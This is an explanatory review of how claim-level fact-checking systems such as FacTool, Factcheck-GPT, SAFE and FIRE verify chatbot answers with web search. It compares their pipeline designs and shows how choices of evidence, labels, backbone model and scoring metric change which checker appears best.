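# Claim-level fact-checking of chatbot answers with web search: how FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and similar systems are compared

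## What a claim-level fact-checker does and what a comparison must settle

A claim-level fact-checker is a program that splits a text into single statements, searches the web for evidence on each one, and asks a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) whether the statement is true. The text is usually an answer from a chatbot such as ChatGPT. FacTool and Factcheck-GPT, both from 2023, are early examples that later work still uses as baselines. Researchers built these programs because chatbots state errors as fluently as facts, and because human checking is slow and expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports a cost of about $4 for each short biography that freelancers checked against Wikipedia. The programs also make mistakes. Several groups have tried to measure how many and to find out which program is best, but their results are hard to compare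 because they often measured different things.

### Why one label is not enough

Most long answers are partly true and partly false. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, the average sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of sentences mixed facts supported by Wikipedia with facts that were not. A single label for the whole answer hides this mix, because a biography with one wrong date gets the same "false" as one that is wrong throughout.

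The share of output judged false also depends on whether whole answers or individual statements are counted. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *FACTOOL*, labelled 50 ChatGPT answers, counting an answer as false if it contained any false statement. They labelled 27 answers false, although 177 of the 233 statements across all 50 answers, about three quarters, were true.

The fact-checker also has no correct answer to compare the chatbot's answer with. Such a comparison works for a quiz question with one short solution, but fails for open questions with many correct answers, such as how to play an E major chord on a guitar, an example from *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023). Older research on automatic fact-checking avoided the problem by starting from a ready-made claim, or from a document to check it against. Chern and colleagues point out that someone reading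 a chatbot's answer has neither, so the program must find both.

### From answer to verdict

Suppose a user asks about the Forth Bridge and a chatbot replies: "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and carries trains across the Firth of Forth. John Fowler and Thomas Bouch designed it. It is the most beautiful bridge in Scotland." The second sentence is wrong because Fowler designed the bridge with Benjamin Baker, not Bouch. Bouch had planned an earlier bridge at the same crossing, but its backers dropped it after his Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879. The last sentence of the reply is an opinion.

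Claim extraction turns the whole answer into a list of claims, each a single statement that someone can check on its own. The example yields four claims. The extraction step splits the first two sentences (decomposition) and replaces "it" with "the Forth Bridge" (decontextualisation), because "John Fowler designed it" doesn't identify what he designed. It also drops the opinion, which a web search can't verify.

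The search step receives one claim at a time, turns it into one or more queries, and returns evidence, meaning search snippets or passages from web pages. Then the verifier, a language model, receives the claim together with its evidence and returns a verdict: true, false, or not enough evidence. With invented but realistic search results, the four claims would go through like this:

| Claim | Evidence from the search | Verdict |
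|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | A history page gives the opening date as 4 March 1890. | true |
| The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth. | A travel page describes the rail crossing north of Edinburgh. | true |
| John Fowler was a designer of the Forth Bridge. | An encyclopedia entry credits Fowler and Baker. | true |
| Thomas Bouch was a designer of the Forth Bridge. | The same entry; a page on Bouch's abandoned plan for a bridge over the Forth. | false |

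The fourth row is the most worrying because a careless verifier might well have accepted the claim if the search had returned only the page on Bouch's abandoned plan.

The checker is the whole system of extraction, search and verifier. The backbone model is the language model it calls for its steps. Users can usually swap the backbone, so "FacTool with GPT-3.5" and "FacTool with GPT-4" are the same checker on different backbones. To test whether a checker is right, researchers ask people to judge the same claims, and the human verdict is called the gold label. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the main systems and found that they generally share these three steps, though they name them differently.

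The same answer can be split into claims in more than one way. If the extraction step kept "Fowler and Bouch designed the Forth Bridge" as one claim, it would return three claims instead of four, and the share of true claims would fall from 75% to 67%. Wang and colleagues concede that what counts as an "atomic" claim is subjective.

### False, or only unsupported

A claim is false if good evidence contradicts it, and unsupported if the search finds nothing that settles the matter. If the chatbot had added that Fowler drew his first sketch of the bridge on a train ticket, a search would probably find nothing about this. The verifier should then answer "not enough evidence", because the chatbot may have made the story up or picked it up from a book that is not online.

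Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators judge 320 claims from model answers against Google results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 9 of them (2.8%). The other 42% or so were inconclusive, mostly because the results did not address some part of the claim. Song and colleagues then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, "unsupported", and the output of their checker, VeriScore, does not separate them. The evidence contradicted only about 6% of the claims in the merged category, so an unsupported rate of 45% is not an error rate of 45%.

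It is harder to tell whether the unsupported claims are true or invented. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. The share of true claims fell from 94% for the best-known subjects to 56% for the most obscure, while the share of false claims stayed under 2% and the unverifiable share grew. *LLMPEDIA* interprets the unverifiable claims as knowledge that the web cannot confirm. The numbers fit invention just as well, since a made-up detail about an obscure person is unlikely to be refuted anywhere on the web. An older and much smaller test points towards invention. Min and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT statements about little-known people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, searched the whole web, and found support for 3.

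A source can support a claim that is false. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) notes that checking that a cited page backs a sentence does not establish that the page is right. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit and define their score relative to a source that the reader already trusts.

### Checking a text and scoring a model

People use checkers for two jobs. An editor or ordinary user wants to find the errors in one text, such as the name "Bouch" in the Forth Bridge answer. A developer scores a language model by running the checker over its answers to many prompts and reporting factual precision, the share of claims that the checker judges true or supported. The Forth Bridge answer has a factual precision of 75%.

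AI companies routinely use fact-checkers to score their models' answers. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its model o3 list the claims in each answer to two public sets of prompts, look them up with a browsing tool in batches of ten, and mark each as true, false or unsure. A grading model with web access did similar work on answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic, and its judgements matched those of people on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still relied on a web-connected grader.

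The two jobs need different measures because mistakes on single claims can cancel out in a total. Suppose two checkers each judge the same 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. Checker A misses 10 of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10 true ones. It therefore passes 80 claims and reports a factual precision of 80%, which is correct, although it found only half the errors and half its warnings are false alarms. An editor would prefer checker B, which catches 16 of the false claims and rejects no true ones, even though the factual precision it reports, 84%, is four points too high.

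Min and colleagues found this in real data. Human labels put the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 58.3%. An automatic method built on a small LLaMA model estimated 58.7%, while one that used ChatGPT as the verifier estimated 65.1%. But the ChatGPT verifier was better at identifying individual unsupported claims, with an F1 (a score that falls with both missed errors and false alarms) of 80 against 70. The LLaMA method's errors happened to cancel out on ChatGPT's biographies, but not on those from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI, where its estimate was 9.9 points off and the ChatGPT method's was 0.8 points off. So a checker meant for scoring models needs evidence that its totals are close to the human ones for each kind of model it will score.

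Scoring also has to account for how much a model says, because a model can raise its factual precision by writing less. *HalluLens* (2025) reports a 2024 example in which Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on a measure that also rewards the number of supported facts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on that measure. The ranking of models can also depend on whether a comparison counts incorrect claims or answers with major errors. In OpenAI's chart of the GPT-5 results, o3 has a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a larger share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%), though both gaps are small.

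### What a comparison has to settle

To determine which checker is better, researchers must first settle on the claims, the evidence, the labels, the score, the backbone model and the budget.

Wang, Wang and colleagues skipped extraction and gave every checker the same human-annotated claims. The verdicts are therefore comparable, but they don't show whether each checker would have extracted those claims from the answer itself. Wang and colleagues deliberately collected answers likely to contain errors, so a checker's results on their set don't show how often it would raise a false alarm in everyday use.

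The evidence a checker reads may matter more than anything else. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) ran one model on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, and varied only the evidence it read. The model gave the right verdict on 38% of claims with a single round of search, 48% with a second round where needed, and 87% with evidence chosen by human annotators. On 55 climate claims, accuracy ranged only from 56% to 71%, and the extra round of search lowered it slightly. The samples are small, but the gap of almost 50 points on AVeriTeC is too large to be noise. Comparing two checkers that use different search tools therefore largely means comparing the search tools.

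A comparison also depends on how its test claims are labelled. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) removed the "not supported" claims from its test sets so that every remaining claim was either true or false. This leaves out the cases where the right verdict is "not enough evidence". Gold labels can also be wrong. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training judged claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, with claims whose answers were already known hidden among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. About four in five of the hidden claims contained an error, most of them planted, so the figure mainly reflects how easily an expert misses a well-made mistake, which a gold label is supposed to catch.

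A program that checks nothing can still score well on some measures. For example, a program that calls every claim true is right on 76% of FacTool's 233 claims.

Running two fact-checkers on different backbone models can hide a difference between their designs or make one appear where none exists. In Chern and colleagues' own test, moving FacTool from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised its claim-level F1 from 81 to 89. Wang, Wang and colleagues later ran FacTool on GPT-3.5 and Factcheck-GPT on GPT-4, so Factcheck-GPT's better results could have come from its design, its backbone or both.

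Time and cost affect whether people will use even the most accurate checker. In the same study, FacTool needed about half an hour and $15 to check 765 claims, while Factcheck-GPT needed more than seven and a half hours and $40. The most accurate checker in Huang and colleagues' comparison costs $1.16 per claim, or nearly $900 for 765 claims.

### From FacTool to 2026

FActScore appeared in May 2023 and checked biographies against Wikipedia. FacTool followed in July 2023 and took its evidence from Google, with separate routines for computer code, arithmetic and scientific citations. Factcheck-GPT came in November 2023 with Factcheck-Bench, a set of 94 ChatGPT answers that annotators had labelled at every step of fact-checking, including the final verdict.

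Work in 2024 largely aimed to make the method more general and cheaper. SAFE used a language-model agent to search Google for each fact. OpenFactCheck (May) combined parts of several checkers in one software framework, and VeriScore (June) checked only claims that evidence could plausibly settle. FIRE (November) searched only when the backbone model's confidence was low, which Xie and colleagues report cut search costs by a factor of 16.5. *VeriFastScore* (2025) continued the effort to make checking faster.

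By 2026 researchers had turned to a harder kind of text, the long research reports that AI agents compile from web searches. Huang and colleagues ran Factcheck-GPT, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE on claims from such reports, all with GPT-4.1 as the backbone. None exceeded 58.5% accuracy in choosing between two verdicts, while Huang and colleagues' own checker, which reads whole documents, reached 83.4%. The older checkers were designed for short factual statements, so these results are weak evidence of how well they check ordinary chatbot answers. Researchers still use them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) scores language models with VeriScore on a GPT-5 backbone, and *ElementCheck* (August 2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines.

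## How FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and their successors work

Most web-search checkers follow FacTool's outline but change the search method or the possible verdicts. Chern and colleagues divide FacTool's work on knowledge questions into five steps: claim extraction, query generation, querying the search engine, evidence collection, and a judgement they call agreement verification. A language model extracts the claims, writes the queries and makes the judgement, while ordinary software runs the searches and collects the evidence.

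### FacTool's five steps

To extract claims, FacTool gives GPT-3.5 the whole answer and instructs it to list every claim a person could verify, replace pronouns with names, and keep each claim to at most 15 words. Chern and colleagues add two worked examples from RoSE, a collection of summaries that people had already split into facts. One example splits three sentences about the tennis player Tomas Berdych into seven claims, several of which overlap. For instance, one claim gives the score of a match, and the next repeats the score and adds that the match took place on Saturday. If GPT-3.5 splits claims the same way, a single wrong score will produce two false claims and lower the answer's factual precision twice.

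The backbone model then writes two search queries for each claim. Chern and colleagues ask for "skeptical" queries, and their examples leave out the doubtful detail. For the claim that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter, the queries are "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter". This helps because a search engine ranks pages that match the query higher. "Thomas Bouch Forth Bridge" would bring up Bouch's abandoned plan, while "Who designed the Forth Bridge?" would bring up Fowler and Baker. The model doesn't always follow the examples. When checking whether a digital artwork called "Everydays" sold for $69 million, it included the price in one of its queries, "$69 million Everydays artwork".

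FacTool sends the queries to Serper, a paid service that returns Google results in machine-readable form. FacTool collects the snippets under the ordinary results, along with any answer box or fact panel, and doesn't open the pages.

In the last step, the verifier reads the claim and the snippets, writes out its reasoning, and returns true or false, with a correction if it finds an error. The prompt allows it to use the evidence "if needed", so it may also answer from what it learned in training. Chern and colleagues require several pieces of evidence for a verdict of false but not for one of true. They provide no verdict for missing evidence, so the verifier must still return true or false when the snippets don't address the claim.

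These steps worked as intended on one claim from their tests, ChatGPT's statement that Argentina had not won the World Cup since 1986. FacTool searched for "Last time Argentina won the World Cup" and a similar phrase. Some of the returned snippets listed the 2022 win, while others, evidently older, gave 1986 as the latest. GPT-4 correctly labelled the claim false. It would probably have labelled it true without the search results, because its training data mostly ended in 2021.

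GPT-3.5 did worse with an easier claim, that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice. The claim is true, but GPT-3.5 returned false because it didn't mention that she was also the first Latina on the Court. Its reasoning rated the claim "partially factual", which became false because FacTool has no verdict for partly true claims.

Chern and colleagues also built versions of FacTool for code, arithmetic and citations. For code, the backbone writes three test inputs and three solutions, and FacTool takes the majority output on each input as correct. The chatbot's code passes if it gives the same outputs, so the method fails when the backbone's solutions share a bug. For arithmetic, the backbone turns each calculation into a line of Python, which catches wrong results but not a correct calculation that answers the wrong question. For citations, FacTool looks up the title on Google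 Scholar and compares the title, year and authors with the result. It can reject a real paper just because the title is abbreviated.

### Factcheck-GPT's eight steps

Wang and colleagues laid out Factcheck-GPT's eight steps both as a plan for an automatic checker and as a labelling scheme for human annotators. Three of the steps prepare the claims. Decomposition (step 1) splits the answer into sentences and each sentence into claims. It works sentence by sentence because Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tends to lose or invent details when it turns a whole answer into claims at once.

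Decontextualisation (step 2) sometimes takes more than replacing a pronoun. In an answer about Canada, ChatGPT wrote that Elizabeth II was also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. Without the rest of the answer, a reader can't tell that "other" means "other than Canada", so the rewritten claim is that she was queen of 16 realms, including Canada.

The check-worthiness step (step 3) sorts statements into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions, and other remarks, such as "As a language model, I cannot...". Only factual claims go on to the search, and Wang and colleagues also leave out common-sense facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. FacTool has no separate step for this and relies on its extraction prompt to select the statements worth checking.

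For retrieval (step 4), ChatGPT writes search queries and Google returns pages. Factcheck-GPT then goes further than FacTool by splitting the text of the pages into passages, ranking them by how closely their words and meaning match the query, and keeping the best five for each claim. A passage can include the sentence that a snippet cuts off. But the ranking measures only how relevant a passage looks, so a forum post can rank above an encyclopedia.

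Stance detection (step 5) then compares each passage separately with the claim. Wang and colleagues use four labels and illustrate them with the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. A passage that describes Musk as the CEO of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter would get "partial support", because it confirms one of the three roles and doesn't mention the other two. A passage that confirmed all three would get "support". One that named somebody else as chief engineer would get "refute", because that label requires a clearly opposite fact. A passage about Tesla's sales would be "irrelevant".

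The SpaceX claim also shows that the labels depend on how a system extracts claims. A stricter splitter would have produced three claims, one for each role. The same passage would then support the claim about the CEO and be irrelevant to the other two, so "partial support" would not apply to any of them.

The checker must then combine the stances into a verdict of true, false or not enough evidence, and decide whether the claim needs correcting (step 6). Wang and colleagues gave their human annotators rules for this:

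- Ignore irrelevant passages.
- Leave a claim alone if the remaining passages support it, and edit it if they refute it.
- If some passages support the claim and others refute it, weigh how many there are on each side and how reliable their sources are.
- If one passage supports part of the claim and another refutes a different part, correct only the refuted part.

The reliability of sources can matter a great deal. For a claim about which bodies in the solar system have land, the search returned Wikipedia's article on land and a Reddit thread about how a city could exist on Neptune in a video game. A person can easily dismiss the thread, but a program that counted each source as one vote would give it the same weight as the article. Wang and colleagues say that how to handle conflicting evidence is an open question.

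The last two steps correct the answer. Claim editing (step 7) can delete a claim, delete part of it, or replace part of it. In the Forth Bridge example, it replaces "Thomas Bouch" with "Benjamin Baker". Revision (step 8) combines the edited claims with the true claims and the unchecked statements in their original order, and removes repetition. FacTool's verifier also writes corrections, but FacTool has no step that inserts them into the answer.

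The extra steps help researchers find where an error arose. If a checker passes the claim about Bouch, its final verdict shows only that it missed an error. With human labels for every step, a researcher can see whether the search returned nothing relevant, the model misread a relevant passage, or it read each passage correctly but combined them badly. Wang and colleagues tested five tasks separately: spotting sentences with factual content, classifying claims, judging stance, deciding true or false, and revising the answer. They also found that people could not settle 222 of the 661 check-worthy claims, about a third, from the passages the program had retrieved, so even a perfect verifier could not have settled them from that evidence alone.

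Results published under the name Factcheck-GPT don't necessarily come from these eight steps, so comparing its scores across papers partly means comparing different programs. In *Factcheck-Bench*, the name refers to a GPT-4 verifier with Google search. For the comparison in *OpenFactCheck*, Wang and colleagues used an implementation based on AutoGPT, an early program for running a language model as an agent. The version in the *FIRE* comparison had its own page scraper.

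### Searching step by step: SAFE and FIRE

FacTool and Factcheck-GPT generate all their queries for a claim before retrieving any results. If the search returns only pages about Bouch's abandoned plan, neither system can run a follow-up search for who designed the bridge that was built.

SAFE can use the results of one search to write the query for the next. According to Xie and colleagues, it makes a fixed number of searches for every claim, however simple or complicated, and then judges whether all the evidence together supports the claim. Huang and colleagues add that it makes this judgement from snippets. The claim that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 therefore gets as many searches as the claim about Bouch, even if the first result settles it.

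In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on two test sets and counted an average of 107 searches per answer for SAFE and 38 for FIRE.

FIRE merges the search and the verdict into one decision. At each turn the backbone model considers the claim, the evidence collected so far, and its own knowledge from training. If it is confident, it gives a verdict. If not, it writes one new query, and FIRE adds the results to the evidence. After N searches the model has to answer with what it has. In pseudocode:

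```
check(claim, N):
    evidence = []
    repeat up to N times:
        output = model(claim, evidence)      # a verdict or a new query
        if output is a verdict:
            return output
        if output is almost the same as the previous query:
            leave the loop
        evidence = evidence + search(output)
    return final_verdict(claim, evidence)    # must be true or false
```

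This would be roughly SAFE if it lacked the two lines that return an early verdict and always ran the loop N times. Xie and colleagues added the check for repeated queries because the models kept generating the same query even when told to look for something new. In their best configuration, FIRE stops after two nearly identical queries or sets of results in a row. This cut the search bill by about a third without making verdicts less accurate.

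Under this rule, FIRE treats the model as confident if it returns a field named "final_answer" rather than one named "search_query". The rule doesn't use a numerical confidence score. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a separate confidence estimate would be more flexible and easier to interpret.

Because the evidence is empty at the start, the model can also give a verdict from memory, without searching. How often it does so depends on details that have little to do with the claims, such as the output format. On BingCheck, a set of labelled claims, GPT-4o-mini settled most claims without a search when it could write out its reasoning first. When Xie and colleagues told it to output only its decision, it searched at least once for most claims.

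Xie and colleagues also tried requiring at least one or two searches. This roughly doubled search costs without improving the verdicts. They conclude that most claims are too simple to need much searching, and that extra results can add noise. That is plausible for their test claims, which came from ChatGPT answers and often concerned well-known facts. I doubt it holds for claims about events after the model's training ended, where the model can give outdated answers with high confidence.

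A reimplementation of FIRE may use different evidence from the original. In the original, Xie and colleagues pass on the snippets from a search as a single string, while *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) uses the top three Google results for each query. Like FIRE, the 2026 system forces a verdict when the search budget runs out.

### OpenFactCheck's interchangeable parts

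By 2024 there were enough checkers that researchers wanted to know which part of each one mattered most. OpenFactCheck, by Wang and colleagues, splits checkers into the three steps that most of them share, each handled by a separate part: a claim processor, a retriever and a verifier. Users choose the three parts in a configuration file and can mix them, for example by combining Factcheck-GPT's claim processor with RARR's retriever and FacTool's verifier. RARR is an older system that revises a whole text to fit what it finds on the web.

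The parts fit together because each kind has a fixed input and output format. A retriever can call Google or search a stored copy of Wikipedia, as long as it returns a list of passages. The program records everything the parts produce. A user who already has a list of claims can start with the search.

This lets a researcher keep the claims and the verifier the same, swap only the retriever, and attribute any change in the verdicts to the evidence. FIRE is harder to separate in this way because the same model call decides whether to search and what the verdict is. To fit it into the three-part scheme, a developer would have to treat search and verdict as one unit and couldn't swap them separately.

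OpenFactCheck also has a web page where people can paste in a text and choose the parts of the system from menus. A second paper titled *OpenFactCheck* (Iqbal, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this page and gives an example in which the program finds two claims, collects sixteen pieces of evidence, supports one claim and refutes the other. The program then reports a credibility of 50%, which is the answer's factual precision, and an overall judgement of "False", which follows the stricter rule that one false claim makes the whole text false.

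### A checker that chooses its own tools

FacTool has separate versions for knowledge questions, code, arithmetic and citations. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, instead gives one agent all the tools and lets it choose among them for each claim. The agent runs on GPT-5.4 and can search the web, search for papers on arXiv or Semantic Scholar, and run code. Yang instructs it to start with a web search, add a paper search for claims about research, and prefer code for anything it can compute. The agent has up to eight rounds to call tools and read the results.

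It then returns one of three verdicts: confirmed, refuted or uncertain. As in FIRE, no formula determines when the evidence is good enough, and the model decides this for itself. It also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, a short explanation, and a label for the kind of source it relied on:

- L1: running code or another direct test
- L2: academic papers
- L3: official documentation or books
- L4: web pages, news and forums
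- L5: the model's own memory, with no outside evidence

The last label is useful because it shows a reader when the agent has not checked anything. FacTool and FIRE also allow answers from memory but don't mark them. However, the labels are rough. L4 covers both national newspapers and anonymous forum posts, and most claims in Yang's test received that label. The agent also assigns the labels itself, and nobody checked them against human judgements.

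Yang's test provides no evidence that letting the agent choose tools improves its verdicts. A simpler checker that only searched the web did as well as the agent on the claims the agent answered. But GPT-5.4 without any tools was already right on 97% of the 95 claims, which left little room for improvement. Harder claims, especially ones that require consulting a paper or doing a calculation, would test the design better.

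*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent choose its tools. The agent can use Google, Google Scholar, a search for scientific papers, and five tools for reading Wikipedia at different levels of detail. Before the search begins, a separate step breaks the claim into simple relations, such as "Thomas Bouch – designed – Forth Bridge", and notes the claim's topic. The agent then alternates between reasoning and using a tool. It can answer at any point but must answer after five steps.

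*RW-Post* (2026) describes a similar loop for posts that combine text and images. The system plans what to verify, searches the web, runs a reverse image search, and selects the relevant evidence before it gives a verdict with a confidence score. If the score is low, it starts another round. Huang and colleagues instead used existing research agents as verifiers, including one in which a main agent sends a second agent to browse websites.

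### Sharing evidence between claims

All four claims in the Forth Bridge answer concern the same bridge, and one encyclopedia entry might settle them all, but FacTool, SAFE and FIRE would still search for each claim separately. In a sample of answers, Zheng and colleagues found that between 24% and 67% of the links the older checkers retrieved for an answer were repeats. Caching identical queries doesn't solve this problem, because differently worded queries often lead to the same pages.

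MERMAID stores the evidence it has used under the names of the people and things involved. When a new claim mentions the Forth Bridge, for example, the program looks up what it has stored and gives the agent the most relevant sentences before it starts. Cao and colleagues report that this reduces the number of searches. Because MERMAID reuses evidence, a misleading page could affect several verdicts, and the verdict on a claim can depend on which claims came before it. A fair comparison would therefore have to fix the order of the claims or try several orders.

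EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' checker, handles the whole answer in one continuous process. It lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every claim in a group is rated high, EAVer judges the group without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group as a whole, condenses the results into a short memo, and uses the memo to judge all the group's claims. It averaged about three searches per answer, compared with 16 for VeriFastScore, the next fewest in the test.

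Most of the other checkers use prompts to guide an existing model. Zheng and colleagues instead trained small models to carry out the whole process, using 1,447 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude could see the correct verdicts while writing the demonstrations, which may have made its confidence ratings hard to transfer. A small model that learns to copy them could skip the search for claims that Claude had good reason to be sure of but that the small model can't judge reliably without searching. On one test set, training reduced the share of unsupported claims that the main version of EAVer accepted from 89% to 42%. That is still a lot of missed errors for a checker that saves money by skipping searches when its confidence is high.

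VeriFastScore saves work by searching once for each sentence, after which a trained model extracts the claims and judges them together. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* describes it, saves work by extracting claims from larger chunks of text and skipping the search when the model is already confident. For the remaining claims, it uses longer passages from the source documents, because a snippet often doesn't contain enough information to judge a claim.

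### The designs side by side

The table describes each checker as its developers designed it, except where noted. OpenFactCheck has no row because its properties depend on which parts the user selects.

| Checker | Unit checked | Number of searches | Snippets or full pages | Possible verdicts | May the verifier rely on memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool (knowledge questions) | Claim of at most 15 words | Two per claim, both written in advance | Snippets | True, false | Yes, the evidence is optional |
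| Factcheck-GPT | Claim, taken from one sentence | One or more per claim, written in advance | Five passages from full pages | True, false, not enough evidence | Yes, in the *OpenFactCheck* comparison |
| SAFE | Single fact | Fixed number per fact, one after another | Snippets | Supported or not | No, it judges support from the snippets |
| FIRE | Claim | From none to N per claim | Snippets | True, false | Yes, even without a search |
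| Yang's agent | Ready-made claim | Up to eight rounds of tool use | Web and paper search results, code output | Confirmed, refuted, uncertain | Yes, with the label L5 |
| MERMAID | Claim | Up to five steps, plus stored evidence | Search results, Wikipedia text, paper abstracts | True, false | Yes, it can answer at any step |
| EAVer | Group of claims about one person or thing | None for a high-confidence group, otherwise one or more | Search results condensed into a memo | Supported, unsupported | Yes, for high-confidence groups |

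## Scoring a checker: which errors count, and how abstentions are treated

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a false claim, which leaves an error in the text, or flag a true one, which wastes the time of anyone who looks into the warning. Most published scores combine the two in one number, and how researchers combine them can determine which checker scores highest. Some checkers can also answer "not enough evidence", and researchers disagree on whether that counts as a mistake.

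### Rebuilding the counts behind FacTool's scores

For the 177 true and 56 false claims in their test of knowledge questions, Chern and colleagues published FacTool's results only as percentages, but the number of claims behind each percentage is easy to recover. With GPT-4 as the backbone, FacTool passed 85.31% of the true claims, which is 151 of 177. Of all the claims it passed, 93.21% were true, so it must have passed 162 claims, 11 of them false. The rest follows by subtraction:

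| | FacTool passed | FacTool flagged as false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 151 | 26 | 177 |
| False claims | 11 | 45 | 56 |

These counts are derived, not published, but they reproduce the published accuracy of 84.12% exactly. The usual scores are all built from them:

| Score | Meaning | FacTool with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 196 of 233 = 0.84 |
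| True-class precision | Share of passed claims that are true | 151 of 162 = 0.93 |
| True-class recall | Share of true claims that the checker passes | 151 of 177 = 0.85 |
| False-class precision | Share of flagged claims that are false | 45 of 71 = 0.63 |
| False-class recall (hit rate) | Share of false claims that the checker flags | 45 of 56 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of true claims that the checker flags | 26 of 177 = 0.15 |
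| True-class F1 | Harmonic mean of true-class precision and recall | 0.89 |
| False-class F1 | Harmonic mean of false-class precision and recall | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the two F1 scores | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the two recalls | 0.83 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. For each class, it also equals 2C/(2C + M), where C is the number of correct verdicts in that class and M is the total number of mistakes. FacTool made 37 mistakes (26 + 11), so its true-class F1 is 302/(302 + 37) and its false-class F1 is 90/(90 + 37). The same 37 mistakes lower the false-class score more because FacTool made only 45 correct flags, compared with 151 correct passes. True-class F1 is therefore nearly always higher when most claims are true.

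Papers often report "F1" without saying which class it is for. In the FacTool paper, Chern and colleagues report F1 for the true class. *Global-Liar* (2024), a test of how well language models judge statements from around the world, also defines precision for the statements that a model calls true. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tests programs that look for made-up or garbled references in scientific papers, instead treats the bad references as the positive class. A "false positive" is therefore a false claim accepted as true in the FacTool paper, but a valid reference flagged as bad in *HALLMARK*.

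### How the choice of class reverses a ranking

Chern and colleagues tested whether searching helps by comparing FacTool with a baseline they call Self-Check. Self-Check prompts the same language model to judge the claim from memory, with either three worked examples or none. The table gives the derived results for every version and for two programs that do no checking.

| Checker | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims flagged (of 177) | Accuracy | True-class F1 | False-class F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
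|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool, GPT-4 | 45 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Self-Check, GPT-4, three examples | 34 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Self-Check, GPT-4, no examples | 30 | 27 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| FacTool, GPT-3.5 | 43 | 47 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Self-Check, GPT-3.5, three examples | 18 | 33 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
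| Self-Check, GPT-3.5, no examples | 16 | 17 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Calls every claim true | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Calls every claim false | 56 | 177 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With GPT-3.5, Self-Check without examples beats FacTool on true-class F1, 0.85 to 0.81, but scores much lower on false-class F1, 0.36 to 0.59. Going by the true-class score, Chern and colleagues conclude that FacTool did worse here and attribute this to faulty reasoning. In one case, the evidence showed that a Japanese man had created the modern fortune cookie in San Francisco, and GPT-3.5 treated this as proof that the cookie was not invented in the United States. FacTool's 47 false alarms, in which it marked true claims as false, fit that explanation. But FacTool also caught 43 of the 56 false claims, while Self-Check caught only 16.

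FacTool finds 27 more errors than the other checker but raises 30 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing an error is more than about 1.1 times as bad as raising a false alarm, as it would be for most editors.

With GPT-4, FacTool catches 11 more false claims than the better Self-Check and flags only one more true claim, so it does better on every score. FacTool already caught most of the false claims with GPT-3.5. Switching to GPT-4 hardly changed that number (43 against 45), but it cut the number of true claims FacTool wrongly flagged from 47 to 26.

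On the knowledge claims, a program that calls every claim true has a true-class F1 of 0.86, higher than any GPT-3.5 version and higher than GPT-4's Self-Check without examples. This baseline depends on the share of claims that are true. It is 0.93 on Chern and colleagues' 284 arithmetic steps, where a smaller share is false, and 0.30 on their 186 citations, most of which are wrong. The best GPT-3.5 Self-Check on arithmetic also scores 0.93, so by this measure it does no better than approving everything. Calling every knowledge claim false gives a false-class F1 of 0.39, which is higher than the score of GPT-3.5's Self-Check.

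Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy expose both of these empty strategies. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used macro-F1 for this reason in *Verifying the Verifiers*, which compared 13 models on statements from 14 datasets. They also selected the statements so that about half belonged to each class. Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret, because any program that ignores the claim scores 0.5 on average, whatever the mix of classes. But both metrics are averages, so a checker that misses many errors can tie with one that raises many false alarms. Readers therefore also need the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

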